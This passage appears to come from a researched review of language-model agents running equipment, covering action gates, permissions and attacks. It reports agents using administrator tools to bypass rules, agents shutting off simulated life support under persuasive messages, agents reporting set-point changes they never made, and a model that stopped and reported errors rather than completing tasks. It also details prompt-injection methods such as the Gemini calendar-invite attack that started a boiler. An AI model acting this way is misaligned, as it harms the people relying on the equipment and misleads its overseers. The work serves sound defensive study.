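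Making the gate compulsory did matter for a simple program that never used it voluntarily. With false solar data, the program caused violations in all 52 unsafe cases when the gate was optional and in none when it was compulsory, although the program could then release no solar power. A compulsory gate therefore protects against an agent that skips the check, but not against the gate's own mistakes.

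### Gates whose evidence the attacker cannot change

In another experiment, the gate used data that the attacker could not tamper with. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a small simulated grid that started with overloaded lines. A language model had to issue a series of orders to relieve the overloads, and the gate tested each order on an exact copy of the live simulator before applying it.

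The attacker could rewrite the model's instructions, insert a false statement that all readings were normal, or tell it to stall. In 60 attack episodes, the grid never ended up worse off than if the agent had done nothing, and the system never falsely reported that the grid had recovered. However, an attack did not count as successful if the agent merely stalled and left lines overloaded. The false readings reached only the language model, since the gate used the simulator's true state. The result shows that a gate with sound evidence can contain a misled agent, but it does not address Xia's problem of corrupted evidence.

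Zhou and colleagues also found that a gate can be too strict. Without an attack, a gate that accepted only orders that cleared every overload at once prevented recovery in all 120 episodes, because recovery took several steps. A gate that checked only the total overload allowed recovery in 96 episodes, but it could accept an order that made one line's overload much worse. For example, if an order changed the overloads on two lines from 10 units each to 19 and 0.1, the gate would accept it because the total would fall from 20 to 19.1.

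Their own gate rejects any order that overloads a new line or makes an existing overload more than slightly worse. It allowed recovery in all 120 episodes. In a separate set of 120 attacks that tried to concentrate the overload on one line, it accepted none, while the gate based on total overload accepted 43.

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) compared both situations using simulated data from aircraft engines. Software uses sensor readings to estimate how many operating cycles an engine has left, and from that estimate a language-model agent decides how urgently the engine needs maintenance. A checker makes its own decision from the same estimate and sends the agent's answer back if the two decisions differ.

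The checker cut the share of successful attacks from 29% to zero when the attacker planted text in maintenance documents, because the text could not change the sensor readings. But when the attacker altered the readings themselves to make healthy engines look close to failure, adding the checker raised harmful decisions from 54% to 88% of the cases in which one was possible. The agent had often responded cautiously by ordering an inspection, but the checker rejected that answer and pushed the agent towards immediate maintenance. Most of the harm was unnecessary maintenance, which is expensive but doesn't destroy an engine.

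Arunkumar and colleagues then added a check against the engine's history. An engine's remaining life should not increase between repairs, and it can fall by at most one cycle per cycle of operation. A sudden drop from 100 cycles to 5 is therefore suspicious, even if the sensor readings look plausible on their own. With both checks, harmful decisions fell to 12%. The history check depends on sound earlier readings, so an attacker who changes the readings slowly enough can shift the history as well.

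### Messages sent to a simulated control room

False instructions can be dangerous even when every reading is correct. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated nuclear control room run by five language-model agents. One agent has final authority, two run the reactor and turbine sides, one does minor field work, and a safety adviser reviews decisions. The simulator tracks six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the reactor core, and a run ends when the plant loses any of them.

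The attacker cannot operate the plant or alter its readings. It sends up to ten messages per session as an apparent outsider, a supposed colleague, a supplier or a compromised AI assistant. After each message, the attacker learns a little about its effect and can adapt the next. Fixed rules classify every order by its possible impact, forbid some orders and send the more serious ones to a simulated human approver.

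Lee and colleagues first generated new attacks against each of two models, then replayed the same 149 recorded sessions against four models without adapting the messages to the replies.

| Model running the control room | Safety function lost, new attacks | Safety function lost, replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Not tested | 12.1% |
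| Qwen3.5 35B | Not tested | 11.4% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 mini against new attacks but had the best result against replayed ones. Adaptation probably explains part of the difference, but the two sets of sessions also differed in other ways. An operator who tested an agent only with replayed attacks could underestimate its vulnerability. Both models' developers have since released newer versions, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

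None of the 149 recorded sessions defeated all four models, but 50 defeated at least one. This suggests that requiring several different models to agree on an order could help. Lee and colleagues treat this result as a best case, because an attacker who knew about the requirement could look for messages that work on all the models.

Adding defences had inconsistent effects. With a safety adviser present and the plant initially running normally, ten extra layers of rules and checks reduced GPT-5.4 mini's losses from 18.1% to 1.4% but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's from 33.3% to 43.1%. The adviser ran on the same model as the rest of the team, and the Claude adviser approved many requests from supposed authorities that the GPT adviser vetoed. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent may have the same weaknesses, even if it sees different evidence. Each percentage comes from only 72 sessions,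 so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The simulator is a simplified text model of a plant, so its results show whether messages can manipulate a team of agents but are weak evidence of how a real reactor would respond. A session counts as a successful attack if the plant loses a safety function at any point, so the agents' ordinary mistakes could contribute to the attack success rates. Such mistakes are common in this kind of work. *Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control* describes tests without an attacker, in which agents followed a 26-step procedure for shutting down and restarting a simulated reactor. A single agent had an overall completion rate of 66%, and a team of agents had a rate of 78%.

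### An agent in charge of life support

Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, measured how agents behaved with and without an attack. A language model ran the life-support equipment of a simulated lunar habitat, with instructions to keep its four crew members alive. Starting in the seventh four-hour shift, the attacker added messages to the accurate readings that the agent had to check, arguing over several shifts that protecting the crew was not the agent's job. The attacker could not change the readings or touch the equipment.

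In 38 full-length episodes without an attack, no agent shut down life support. Under the main attack, agents shut it down in 90 episodes, and the whole crew died in 30 of them. In 70 of the 90, the agent switched the equipment off before any message had named it, so a filter looking for dangerous commands in the text would have acted too late.

The outcome depended heavily on how the agent's instructions described the message channel. Grok 4.7 shut down life support in all six episodes when its instructions presented the messages as its own assignment, but in none of six when they presented the same messages as coming from a peer. With the messages presented as an assignment, GPT-5.6 models issued a shutdown in 16 of 17 episodes in one set of tests, but usually restored the equipment as the air got worse. GPT-6 models issued a shutdown in 1 of 33, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. Habdank selected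 attacks that had worked on earlier models and did not redesign them for the newer ones, so these figures don't show how well the newer models would resist an attack designed for them.

An agent may also behave differently if it suspects that nobody is really in danger. Habdank removed clues such as a frozen clock and placeholder crew names, but in 54 of 72 episodes Grok 4.7 still referred to a simulation in its recorded reasoning before the attack. It still cut life support in all six episodes in which it received the messages as an assignment, including five in which it had referred to a simulation. The experiment cannot show whether the model would have done the same in a habitat it believed to be real.

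The agent had permission to set the power of every life-support machine to zero, and no action gate checked its commands. Habdank counted a shutdown only when one of three machines was at zero power, so a gate that rejected zero power while people were aboard would have blocked every shutdown in the experiment, whatever the agent concluded from the messages. The agent could still have set the power dangerously low.

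## Experiments on agents with more access than they need

The agent in Habdank's lunar habitat could cut the power to every life-support machine, although its job never required that. It used this access only under attack. Other researchers have tested whether agents use excess access when nobody is attacking them, and whether narrower access makes attacks fail.

### Choosing the more powerful tool

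Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, wrote 544 simulated tasks, such as changing a software setting or enrolling a student in a course. For each task, the agent had six tools, any of which could complete the task alone. Three were standard tools that followed the normal procedure, and three were high-privilege tools with broader powers, such as writing directly to a database or overriding the usual checks. The first call to each standard tool always returned a temporary error, but a second call succeeded. The researchers counted the tasks in which a model used a high-privilege tool while at least one standard tool was still untried.

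Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. Rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. Tasks involving computing infrastructure had some of the highest rates, including 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2. In one enrolment task, a small model received an error message with an instruction to retry. It instead used an administrator's tool, which enrolled the student and bypassed the course's entry rules.

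Failed calls seemed to make models more likely to choose the powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running the same tasks on three small models with and without the errors. The rate of choosing powerful tools rose from 8.1% without errors to 56.6% with them for Qwen3-8B, and from 6.1% to 63.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. It stayed at 12.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, partly because that model often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist.

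If industrial agents behave similarly, an agent that passes its tests on a reliable network may start using override tools when a radio link to a pumping station drops out. The exact rates are less dependable because they depend heavily on details such as how the researchers ran the model. Yang and colleagues measured 55.9% for the same Llama model. Developers have also released newer versions of several of these models.

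### Instructions, labels and further training

Parkinson and colleagues tried two simple remedies on eight models. One was an instruction to use the minimum necessary permissions and to retry tools at the same privilege level before using more powerful ones. The other was a label on each tool giving its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege score from 1 to 10. The table shows six of the models.

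| Model | High-privilege tool used before trying every standard tool, no remedy | High-privilege tool used at any point, no remedy | Same, with both remedies | Tasks completed with standard tools only, no remedy | Same, with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 70.4% | 63.4% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 39.3% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 51.3% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
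| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 57.0% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

The original measure, in the first column of figures, understates the problem because it doesn't count cases where a model tries each standard tool once and then uses a high-privilege one, even though a second call to any standard tool would have worked. Kimi K2.5 overreached in 18% of tasks by that measure, but it used a high-privilege tool in 87%.

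Privilege labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. On one publishing task, Qwen3.5-397B without labels tried one standard tool and then a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three standard tools before using the same powerful one. When it was also given the instruction, it retried the first tool and succeeded. Labels showing irrelevant response times did not reduce overreach in any model, so the privilege information seems to matter.

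Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely overreached, but without the remedies it completed only 20% of tasks by any means. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The instruction alone raised that rate to 32%. Stopping may leave a tank draining at a waterworks, whereas in an office someone loses a few minutes.

Yang and colleagues also trained three small models to prefer standard tools. The models first learned from 1,994 worked examples, then practised on new tasks with a reward of 1 for finishing with standard tools only and −1 for using a powerful one too early. Qwen3-8B's rate of overreach fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The other two models ended at 39.7% and 18.9%, and all three kept at least 95% of their scores on general tests. Ordinary safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, sharply reduced harmful behaviour in two other models, but one's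 rate of overreach fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% and the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

In all these tests the agent had permission to use every tool, and the powerful tools did what the user asked. The rates therefore measure unnecessary use of access, which may or may not cause harm. An operator could reduce them to zero by removing the three powerful tools. The agent might then leave some tasks unfinished, although Köhle and colleagues found that splitting control of their simulated factory among six agents did not reduce success.

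### Tracking where an order came from

An agent has to keep a tool that it sometimes needs. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, which decides whether to allow a tool call based on the information that led to it.

The software maps each task, with users, agents, tools and databases as points and every transfer of information as an arrow. Each tool has fixed labels showing what it acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive the action is, and whether outsiders could have written its output. Before a tool runs, ordinary software outside the language model compares the path on the map with a list of rules. One rule blocks any sensitive change that follows from unfiltered outside information, regardless of how that information is worded.

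In one demonstration, a user installed a web-search agent from an untrusted source. Hidden instructions in the agent made it ask the household's smart-lock agent to unlock the front door before every search. This was another confused deputy attack, because the search agent could not operate the lock itself. SEAgent detected a path from an unverified agent to a sensitive tool and blocked the call.

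SEAgent stopped every attack in two sets of simulated tests, including attempts to cause physical harm through smart-home and similar tools. Without a defence, those physical attacks succeeded in 22% of cases when the malicious text arrived in a tool's output, and in 80% when it came from a reference database. SEAgent wrongly blocked two harmless tasks, both of which used Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Marking Wikipedia as trusted would have let these tasks through, but it would also have let through instructions planted in an article.

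Plant data would pose the same dilemma. If the waterworks labels its level sensor as trusted, a falsified reading can lead to a pump order without breaking a rule. If it labels the sensor as untrusted, the rule blocks every order based on its readings. SEAgent also allows any action that matches no rule, but an operator of dangerous equipment might prefer to block such actions. Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their task only when an outsider manipulates them. The experiments with failing tools contradict this. SEAgent's tested rules would generally not stop an agent that turned to an administrator's tool after a harmless error.

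### Showing a dangerous tool only when the task needs it

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) propose hiding dangerous tools until the agent needs them. An agent asked to summarise an email never sees the tool for sending one. If the task is to reply, the sending tool appears only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. The system must also reject calls to hidden tools, because a model could guess a tool's name.

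To decide what to show, the software lists the facts each tool needs and the facts it produces, then searches for the cheapest chain of tools from the current situation to the goal:

cost of a chain = number of steps + *λ* × total risk

A read-only tool has a risk score of 0, a reversible change 1, and an irreversible or externally visible action 4. The software adds the number of steps in a route to its risk multiplied by *λ*, a weight the operator chooses, and picks the route with the lowest total. Suppose one irreversible action could finish a task in a single step, while a safe route takes four. With *λ* = 2, the shortcut totals 1 + 8 = 9 and the safe route 4, so the software picks the safe route. With *λ* = 0.5, the shortcut totals 3 and the software picks it, but a separate authorisation check still hides the dangerous tool from the agent, so the task stalls. Setting *λ* too low therefore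 causes false refusals.

Iyer and Babu tested this on simulated email, calendar and file tasks, using a program that followed every injected instruction if the necessary tool was visible. They repeated the main comparison with seven language models and got the same attack success rates. The table shows their results beside SEAgent's, but the two projects used different tests, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods.

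| Method | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | False refusals | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | 39% on a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks | 0% | 0% of tasks using one or two tools, 5% of those using three or more | 68% of tool calls correct with its memory feature on, compared with 73% for an undefended agent |
| Risk-aware gating, *λ* = 2 | 100% with every tool visible, 25% when showing only the next useful tool | 0% | 0% | 100% |
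| Risk-aware gating, *λ* = 0.5 | Same | 0% | 50% of tasks that needed a dangerous tool | 89% |

SEAgent's memory feature clears the agent's working context after each request and retrieves only what seems relevant. With it on, correct calls on tasks that needed two tools fell from 74% to 50%, a larger loss than the average. Ji and colleagues measured task completion for teams of agents with the blocking rules switched off, so the false refusal rate for teams is unknown.

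The perfect scores for gating follow largely from its design, because an agent cannot call a tool that the system withholds. The 25% figure also depends on the design of the test, since 20 of the 80 tasks under attack contained a dangerous shortcut. When the researchers let injected text forge the authorisation, attacks on the gated agent again succeeded 25% of the time. An operator using this method would therefore need to protect the source of each authorisation, such as the record that an engineer has approved a valve test.

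### Working out what a task needs

Both methods require someone to know which actions are appropriate. The developer of a phone app can list its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of jobs, and an analyst can check the list against the code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a general-purpose agent has no fixed program, only a request in ordinary language that may change a minute later. Ji and colleagues define overreach as any action outside the smallest set the request requires, but concede that this set is "often not known in advance".

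Software can try to predict which permissions a task needs. For *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) wrote 600 office tasks for a fictional company and labelled each with the permissions it needed, from a list of 15. Compared with granting every permission, limiting each agent to its department's permissions reduced excess risk, a measure that gave dangerous permissions more weight, by 28%. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted its permissions raised the reduction to 84%. But the model withheld a necessary permission in 21% of test tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 23%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, these rates were 11% and 42%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and keep its grants at least 90% accurate, but no tested setting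 did both.

The agent could instead start with little access and ask a person for more. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one company's report that users of its programming agent approved 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests may have been reasonable, but someone who approves nearly everything may stop reading carefully. The paper's untested proposal gives the agent a small permanent allowance and lets it borrow more for a limited time, up to a maximum the owner has set. Borrowing draws on a budget, and powerful permissions use more of it.

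Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that reviewing each agent's permissions separately will miss this danger when one agent can influence another. At the waterworks, a reporting agent might be allowed to write only in the maintenance log. If a control agent reads that log and can change set points, the reporting agent may be able to affect the water level. Parisel presents a mathematical method for finding such chains but does not report an experiment.

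### A permission for a pump-control agent

Much of this difficulty comes from agents that must handle any request. An agent that manages one water tank has a narrow job, more like a phone app's, and engineers already know the tank's limits. They can decide what access the agent needs before it starts, without having to interpret a user's request.

The permission has to cover more than the choice of tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also lists whether the current step needs the tool, what values the agent may enter, how much data comes back, and what the agent may delegate to others. For the tank in the earlier examples, which has a floor area of 20 m² and overflows at 5 metres, a permission might look like this:

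| Part of the permission | Setting |
|---|---|
| What the agent may change | The level set point of this tank |
| Allowed range | 3.0 to 4.2 metres |
| Rate limit | 0.2 metres per change, one change an hour, 0.4 metres of total change a day |
| When a person must decide | Any change beyond these limits, any change within an hour of an operator's own, or any change while the level sensor and flow meter disagree |
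| Expiry | End of the shift, unless an operator renews it |

With these limits, the waterworks can calculate how much harm a manipulated agent could do if the sensor and controller work correctly. From a set point of 4 metres, the agent could raise the level to 4.2 metres or lower it to 3.6 metres in a day. Lowering it that far would reduce the reserve by 0.4 × 20 = 8 m³, a tenth of the water in the tank. Routine adjustments need no approval, so approval requests should be rare enough for an operator to examine each one. The limits would stop the agent from emptying the tank quickly if a burst main required it, which is one reason to let a person override them.

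In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested a similar permission on real equipment, an air-handling plant that keeps a research chamber very dry. Language-model agents tried to raise the humidity or temperature slightly by changing one permitted set point. Independent software checked each order against a range, a maximum step, hourly and cumulative limits, and a waiting time. It also refused orders if a person had recently changed a setting.

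The agents reached their target in 12 of 14 runs. The software refused 25 of their 61 orders. Fifteen were for set points the agents had no permission to change, nine exceeded the cumulative limit, and one was too large a step. The researchers had not told the agents the limits, so some refusals were how the agents discovered them. Eleven of the 15 forbidden orders concerned the chilled-water temperature, which the plant's guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply air, so some of them may have been sensible. The experiment had no comparison run without the limits, so it cannot show how much harm the refusals prevented.

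The software's own record of orders also showed that, in at least four runs, the agents reported changes they had never made. One agent issued no order for more than three hours while reporting five changes.

An agent's access also depends on where its limits are enforced. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an agent runs a machine that builds mirrors from thin layers of material. Its commands pass through the same interlocks as commands from the operators' panels. But the limits on how fast the power may rise and the requirement that a human approve any new pair of materials are project rules. The machine does not enforce them, so it would not stop an agent that ignored them.

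### From office software to equipment

Most of the evidence on excess access, except for Joo and Kim's plant, comes from simulated office and software tasks, so applying it to pumps and cranes is an inference. The basic mechanism should still work there, since a controller that rejects an order will not move the valve, whatever led the agent to send it. But the rates of overreach, false refusals and lost tasks may be quite different from those measured in the simulations.

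The advice to retry failed calls may also need changing. Retrying was always safe in the tests by Yang and colleagues, but on a real plant a command may reach the pump even though the confirmation gets lost. Repeating "add 5 m³" would then add the water twice, although repeating "set the level to 4 metres" would do no harm.

### When the permitted action is wrong

A narrow permission limits what an agent can do, but it does not ensure that a permitted action suits the actual situation. Suppose the tank's level sensor reads 0.9 metres low. With a set point of 4 metres, the controller holds the water at 4.9 metres, just below the rim. The agent predicts high water demand that evening and raises the set point to 4.2 metres, which its permission allows. The controller then fills the tank towards a true level of 5.1 metres, and the tank overflows unless an independent float switch stops the pump.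 As in the earlier tank example, the flow meter does not reveal a constant error in the level sensor.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by changing the details of an authorised action. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL, a defence that fixes the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any outside text. In the test, a homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text to the message that substituted another ID. The agent followed its approved plan and gave the attacker access. Iyer and Babu likewise exclude wrong inputs to an authorised tool from what they claim gating protects against.

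A tighter permission could list the people who may have access, but then someone would have to add the daughter before the agent could help. For the tank, lowering the upper limit to 3.5 metres would have kept the water at 4.4 metres despite the faulty sensor, but it would also have left a smaller reserve every day. Such a margin only protects against errors up to the size the engineers allowed for. A gate that simulates the result of each order could catch larger errors if it had a measurement of the water level from another source.

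## Tests on robots, buildings, ship sensors and laboratory equipment

Most of the agents described so far controlled simulated equipment. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested the publicly available version of Google's Gemini assistant on real appliances in a flat. They sent calendar invitations that made the assistant turn on a boiler, operate the lights and open the windows, but they attacked only their own accounts.

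### How a calendar entry started a boiler

Gemini uses a central language model, the orchestrator, to plan how to meet each request and call on specialised agents. One of these reads the calendar, and another, Google Home, controls lights, thermostats, locks and other appliances. For protection, Google had designed the specialised agents so that they could not start one another and passed only their output to the orchestrator.

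The researchers wrote instructions into the title of a calendar event. When the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent returned that title with the others, and the orchestrator read it. The title was worded to look like the end of the event list followed by a new request from the user. The request was to wait for the words "thank you" and then have Google Home turn on the boiler. When the user thanked the assistant, the boiler came on.

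The calendar agent had no access to the boiler. The attack worked because the orchestrator could use both that agent and the one that controlled the boiler in the same conversation, and because it could operate the appliances without an effective confirmation step. The assistant became a confused deputy by using its own access to the appliances for a sender who could add an event to the calendar but had no right to control the flat.

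The sender needed only the user's email address, provided that the user's calendar accepted the invitation. In WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), Andy Wen, a security director at Google, contended that the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add events to a calendar. The researchers replied that some of their 14 attacks used an email subject or a document title instead. According to their paper, all three attacks on appliances used calendar entries, so the reply does not resolve Wen's objection to those attacks. The calendar would be more likely to accept an invitation from someone the user already knows, such as a colleague.

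### Google's response

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google says it then added user confirmation for risky operations, including controlling devices, and improved its filters for suspicious links and injected instructions. It tested the changes by rerunning the original attacks and many variations. Wen told WIRED that no malicious hackers had exploited the flaws, and called real-world prompt injection "exceedingly rare".

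Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists user confirmation as one of five layers of defence. Nassi and colleagues write that, when they ran their tests, these layers were either ineffective or not yet in use. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) wrote on behalf of Google's AI security team that prompt injection is not a problem a company can "solve" and move on from. Google can quickly change fixed rules, such as which actions need confirmation and which tools an agent may use one after another, but a model used to recognise attacks needs retraining as new ones appear.

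Asking for confirmation is a better defense against this attack than against the falsified sensor in the water tank. Someone who has just asked about meetings knows they did not ask to operate the boiler, but the person approving pump orders saw a false reading that made each order look correct.

The paper shows that the attacks can work but gives no success rates. The researchers rated 10 of the 14 threats as high risk or worse. Opening the windows was one of four they rated critical, because someone could then photograph the user at home. (WIRED describes shutters rolling up.) The researchers rated the risk of a burglar getting in one step lower. The ratings combine possible harm with ease of attack, so they do not measure how often such attacks occur. Their ratings with a full set of defences were lower, falling from critical to medium for the windows and from high to low for the boiler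 and lights. They assumed that an attacker would then need expertise in AI, powerful computers and months of preparation, but did not test this. Google has an interest in presenting its assistant as safe, while Yair works for SafeBreach, a security company.

### Notices in a robot's kitchen

A robot that can read might also find instructions in its surroundings, for example on a printed notice. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested this in *When Prompts Control Robots*, using simulated robots in a simulated kitchen. GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old OpenAI model, chose the robots' actions. The researchers inserted the text directly into a robot's list of observations rather than having a camera read it from a sign. They expect that errors in reading real signs would make the attack less successful.

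The robot's job was to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. The attack was a command either to break a mug and an egg, or to put a knife in the microwave and close the door. The microwave task takes four steps in the right order. The command reached the robot through its observations or through the task instruction, as if someone had tampered with its job queue. The table shows the average share of harmful steps that the robot completed over five runs.

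| Wording of the attack | Break two objects: observations | Break two objects: task instruction | Knife in microwave: observations | Knife in microwave: task instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain order | 20% | 50% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claim to override the system | 50% | 50% | 25% | 35% |
| False notice of contamination | 70% | 60% | 15% | 40% |
| Text resembling robot commands | 70% | 60% | 5% | 60% |

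The robot mostly ignored a plain order placed among its observations. With more persuasive wording, injecting the text there was about as effective for the short task as putting it in the task instruction. The four-step task usually failed unless the text was in the task instruction. Nagaraja and colleagues explain that the software's planner reads the task instruction, while injected observations reach only the part that picks the next action. This explanation is incomplete, because the planner did pick up injected observations in their later tests.

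Only 6 of the 80 runs with a single robot ended with the food put away and the attack unsuccessful. Even without an attack, the robot failed at this job in 3 of 10 runs.

False information could also stop the robot. In one test, it received a message with a false report that the fridge was leaking coolant and an instruction to put the food in the bin. In nine of ten runs, it put the food in neither the fridge nor the bin. This was harmless in a kitchen, but stopping a pump that supplies a town can cause harm.

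In another job, the robot had to put away the mug that the attack was meant to make it break. It broke the mug first in 19 of 20 runs, so it could not finish the job even when it returned to it. The simulator modeled eggs less realistically, and robots could still slice them after breaking them.

### Whether one robot's error spreads

When several robots worked together, the software put all their observations into one prompt in a fixed order, and the model gave an action for each robot in a single reply. Nagaraja and colleagues planted the contamination notice in one robot's observations and counted the runs in which the other robots did something harmful.

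| Robot that received the notice | Harmful actions by the other robots |
|---|---|
| First of two | Second robot, in 5 of 5 runs |
| Second of two | None in 5 runs |
| First of three | Second and third robots, each in 3 of 5 runs |
| Last of three | None in 5 runs |

The error spread only to robots later in the prompt. The researchers attribute this to the model choosing the first robot's action before it reaches a notice given to the second. But a language model receives the whole prompt before it starts its reply, so this cannot be the full reason. The model may tend to give extra jobs to robots further down the list. When both robots had the notice, the second took three times as many harmful actions as the first.

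In five runs, only the first of the two robots had the notice. In three of those runs, the team also put all the food away, so a supervisor who checked only whether the job was complete would have missed the attack.

The researchers then gave each robot its own call to the model, containing only that robot's observations. In five runs with two robots, the notice no longer spread to the second robot. With the shared call, it spread in three of five runs, but it had spread in all five in an earlier test of the same setup, so results from such small samples are uncertain. The robot that received the notice still obeyed it, and the team completed 50% of the harmful steps, down from 90%.

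Separate calls did not fully contain the error, because the robots still shared a plan and a memory. Eleven of twelve new messages failed to make the second robot do anything harmful. The twelfth claimed that the egg was contaminating the food the second robot had to put away. The first robot's false warning entered the shared memory, and in one of five runs the second robot finished its own job and then broke the egg. Parisel warned about this kind of path between agents.

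Every robot in the experiment could perform every action, and no action gate checked the commands. A gate that blocked commands to break things would have stopped the first attack, however the text spread. The attack involving the knife would have been harder to block, because a kitchen robot has to pick up knives and open microwaves in normal use.

### From text to movement

A model's harmful reply moves a robot only if other software can turn it into valid commands. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an obstacle to jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to ignore its safety rules. Jailbreaks that work on chatbots often fail on robots because the resulting commands contain logical errors or call functions that do not exist.

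In the simulated kitchen, software translated the model's free text into commands the simulator accepted, and nearly every harmful action the model attempted succeeded. More attempts might fail on a real robot, because grippers can slip, paths can be blocked and lighting can be poor.

Huang and colleagues also describe BadRobot, a project that found a model may refuse a request in words but still generate the commands to carry it out. Software that monitored only the conversation would record a refusal even if the robot carried out the request.

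The survey's other main point is that a command's safety depends on context. A command to move forward is safe in an open space and dangerous near a cliff or a person, so a filter cannot assess it from the wording alone. A gate that takes the surroundings into account needs reliable sensors, and false readings could cause it to make wrong decisions, as they did with Xia's simulated gates.

The backdoor test on the wheeled TurtleBot3 used a real robot, but the attacker first had to poison the controller's training, which takes much more preparation than putting a notice on a kitchen counter.

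### False ships on a real vessel's displays

In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) studied what happens when a vessel's AI system receives false reports of nearby ships. They used the *Bauza*, an uncrewed vessel that the University of Plymouth usually operates by remote control. The vessel, its camera and radar, and the recordings it made off Plymouth were real, but the researchers added the false AIS and radar contacts with software. They also held demonstrations at sea, but their error figures measure how confident the system was in each contact, not how the vessel moved.

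Three image-recognition models examined the camera picture, the radar display and the AIS display. Each model marked the objects it found and gave each one a confidence score between 0 and 1. Further software then cross-checked the sensors by asking whether

- another sensor showed the same object,
- the positions matched, and
- the sizes matched, so that an AIS message from an oil tanker had to come with a tanker-sized radar echo.

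Each check that an object passed raised its score by a fixed amount, and each failure lowered it:

*C*(final) = *C*(initial) ± *δ*₁ ± *δ*₂ ± *δ*₃

The software kept the result between 0 and 1. Suppose a false ship starts with a score of 0.7 and each *δ* is 0.3. If it fails all three checks, the sum is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, which the software raises to 0. The ship then appears on the remote operator's screen with a confidence score of 0. The system did not remove suspicious contacts or act on them, so the operator decided what to do.

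A false ship should score 0, so a score of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.49. The table gives the average squared error over 100 examples for each number of false contacts. It also gives the median error, where 1 means complete confidence in a ship that does not exist.

| False contacts | Squared error without cross-checking | Squared error with cross-checking | Median error with cross-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
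| One | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Three | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Five | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Cross-checking eliminated the error from a single false contact, and the paper's claim of "up to 100% reduction" in loss from spoofing comes from this result. With three false contacts, the system still assigned fairly high confidence to most of them. Walter and colleagues suggest that more contacts help the system by giving it more information to compare. This would explain why performance improved from three contacts to five, but not why it fell sharply from one to three. A more likely explanation for the decline is that some of the false contacts matched each other. If a false AIS ship lies close to a false radar echo, each appears to confirm the other.

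The results for other attacks were also mixed. When the researchers added a misleading patch to the camera picture, the system ignored it, reducing the squared error from 0.25 to zero. Retraining the camera model on such patches reduced the error only to 0.20. But when the researchers altered the pixels of the AIS and radar displays, cross-checking reduced the error from 0.50 to 0.32, while ordinary image compression reduced it to 0.20. At sea, however, compression can blur distant boats and buoys into the background.

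Without any attack, cross-checking lowered the squared error of the system's scores for genuine contacts from 0.17 to 0.12 across 300 scenes. It could still reduce the system's confidence in a real small boat that has no AIS transmitter and gives a weak radar echo. An operator might reasonably accept some false ships to avoid missing such a boat.

### The assumption about radar

Cross-checking helps only when the attacker cannot falsify both sensors. AIS messages are easy to fake, and false ones do appear at sea, but Walter and colleagues assume that radar is very difficult to fake. To make a false tanker convincing, an attacker would need something that produces a tanker's radar echo in the right place. The researchers found that a false AIS message that gives a buoy's position could fool a simpler system, and they designed the size check to catch that combination. A false message describing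 a boat about as large as the buoy might still pass.

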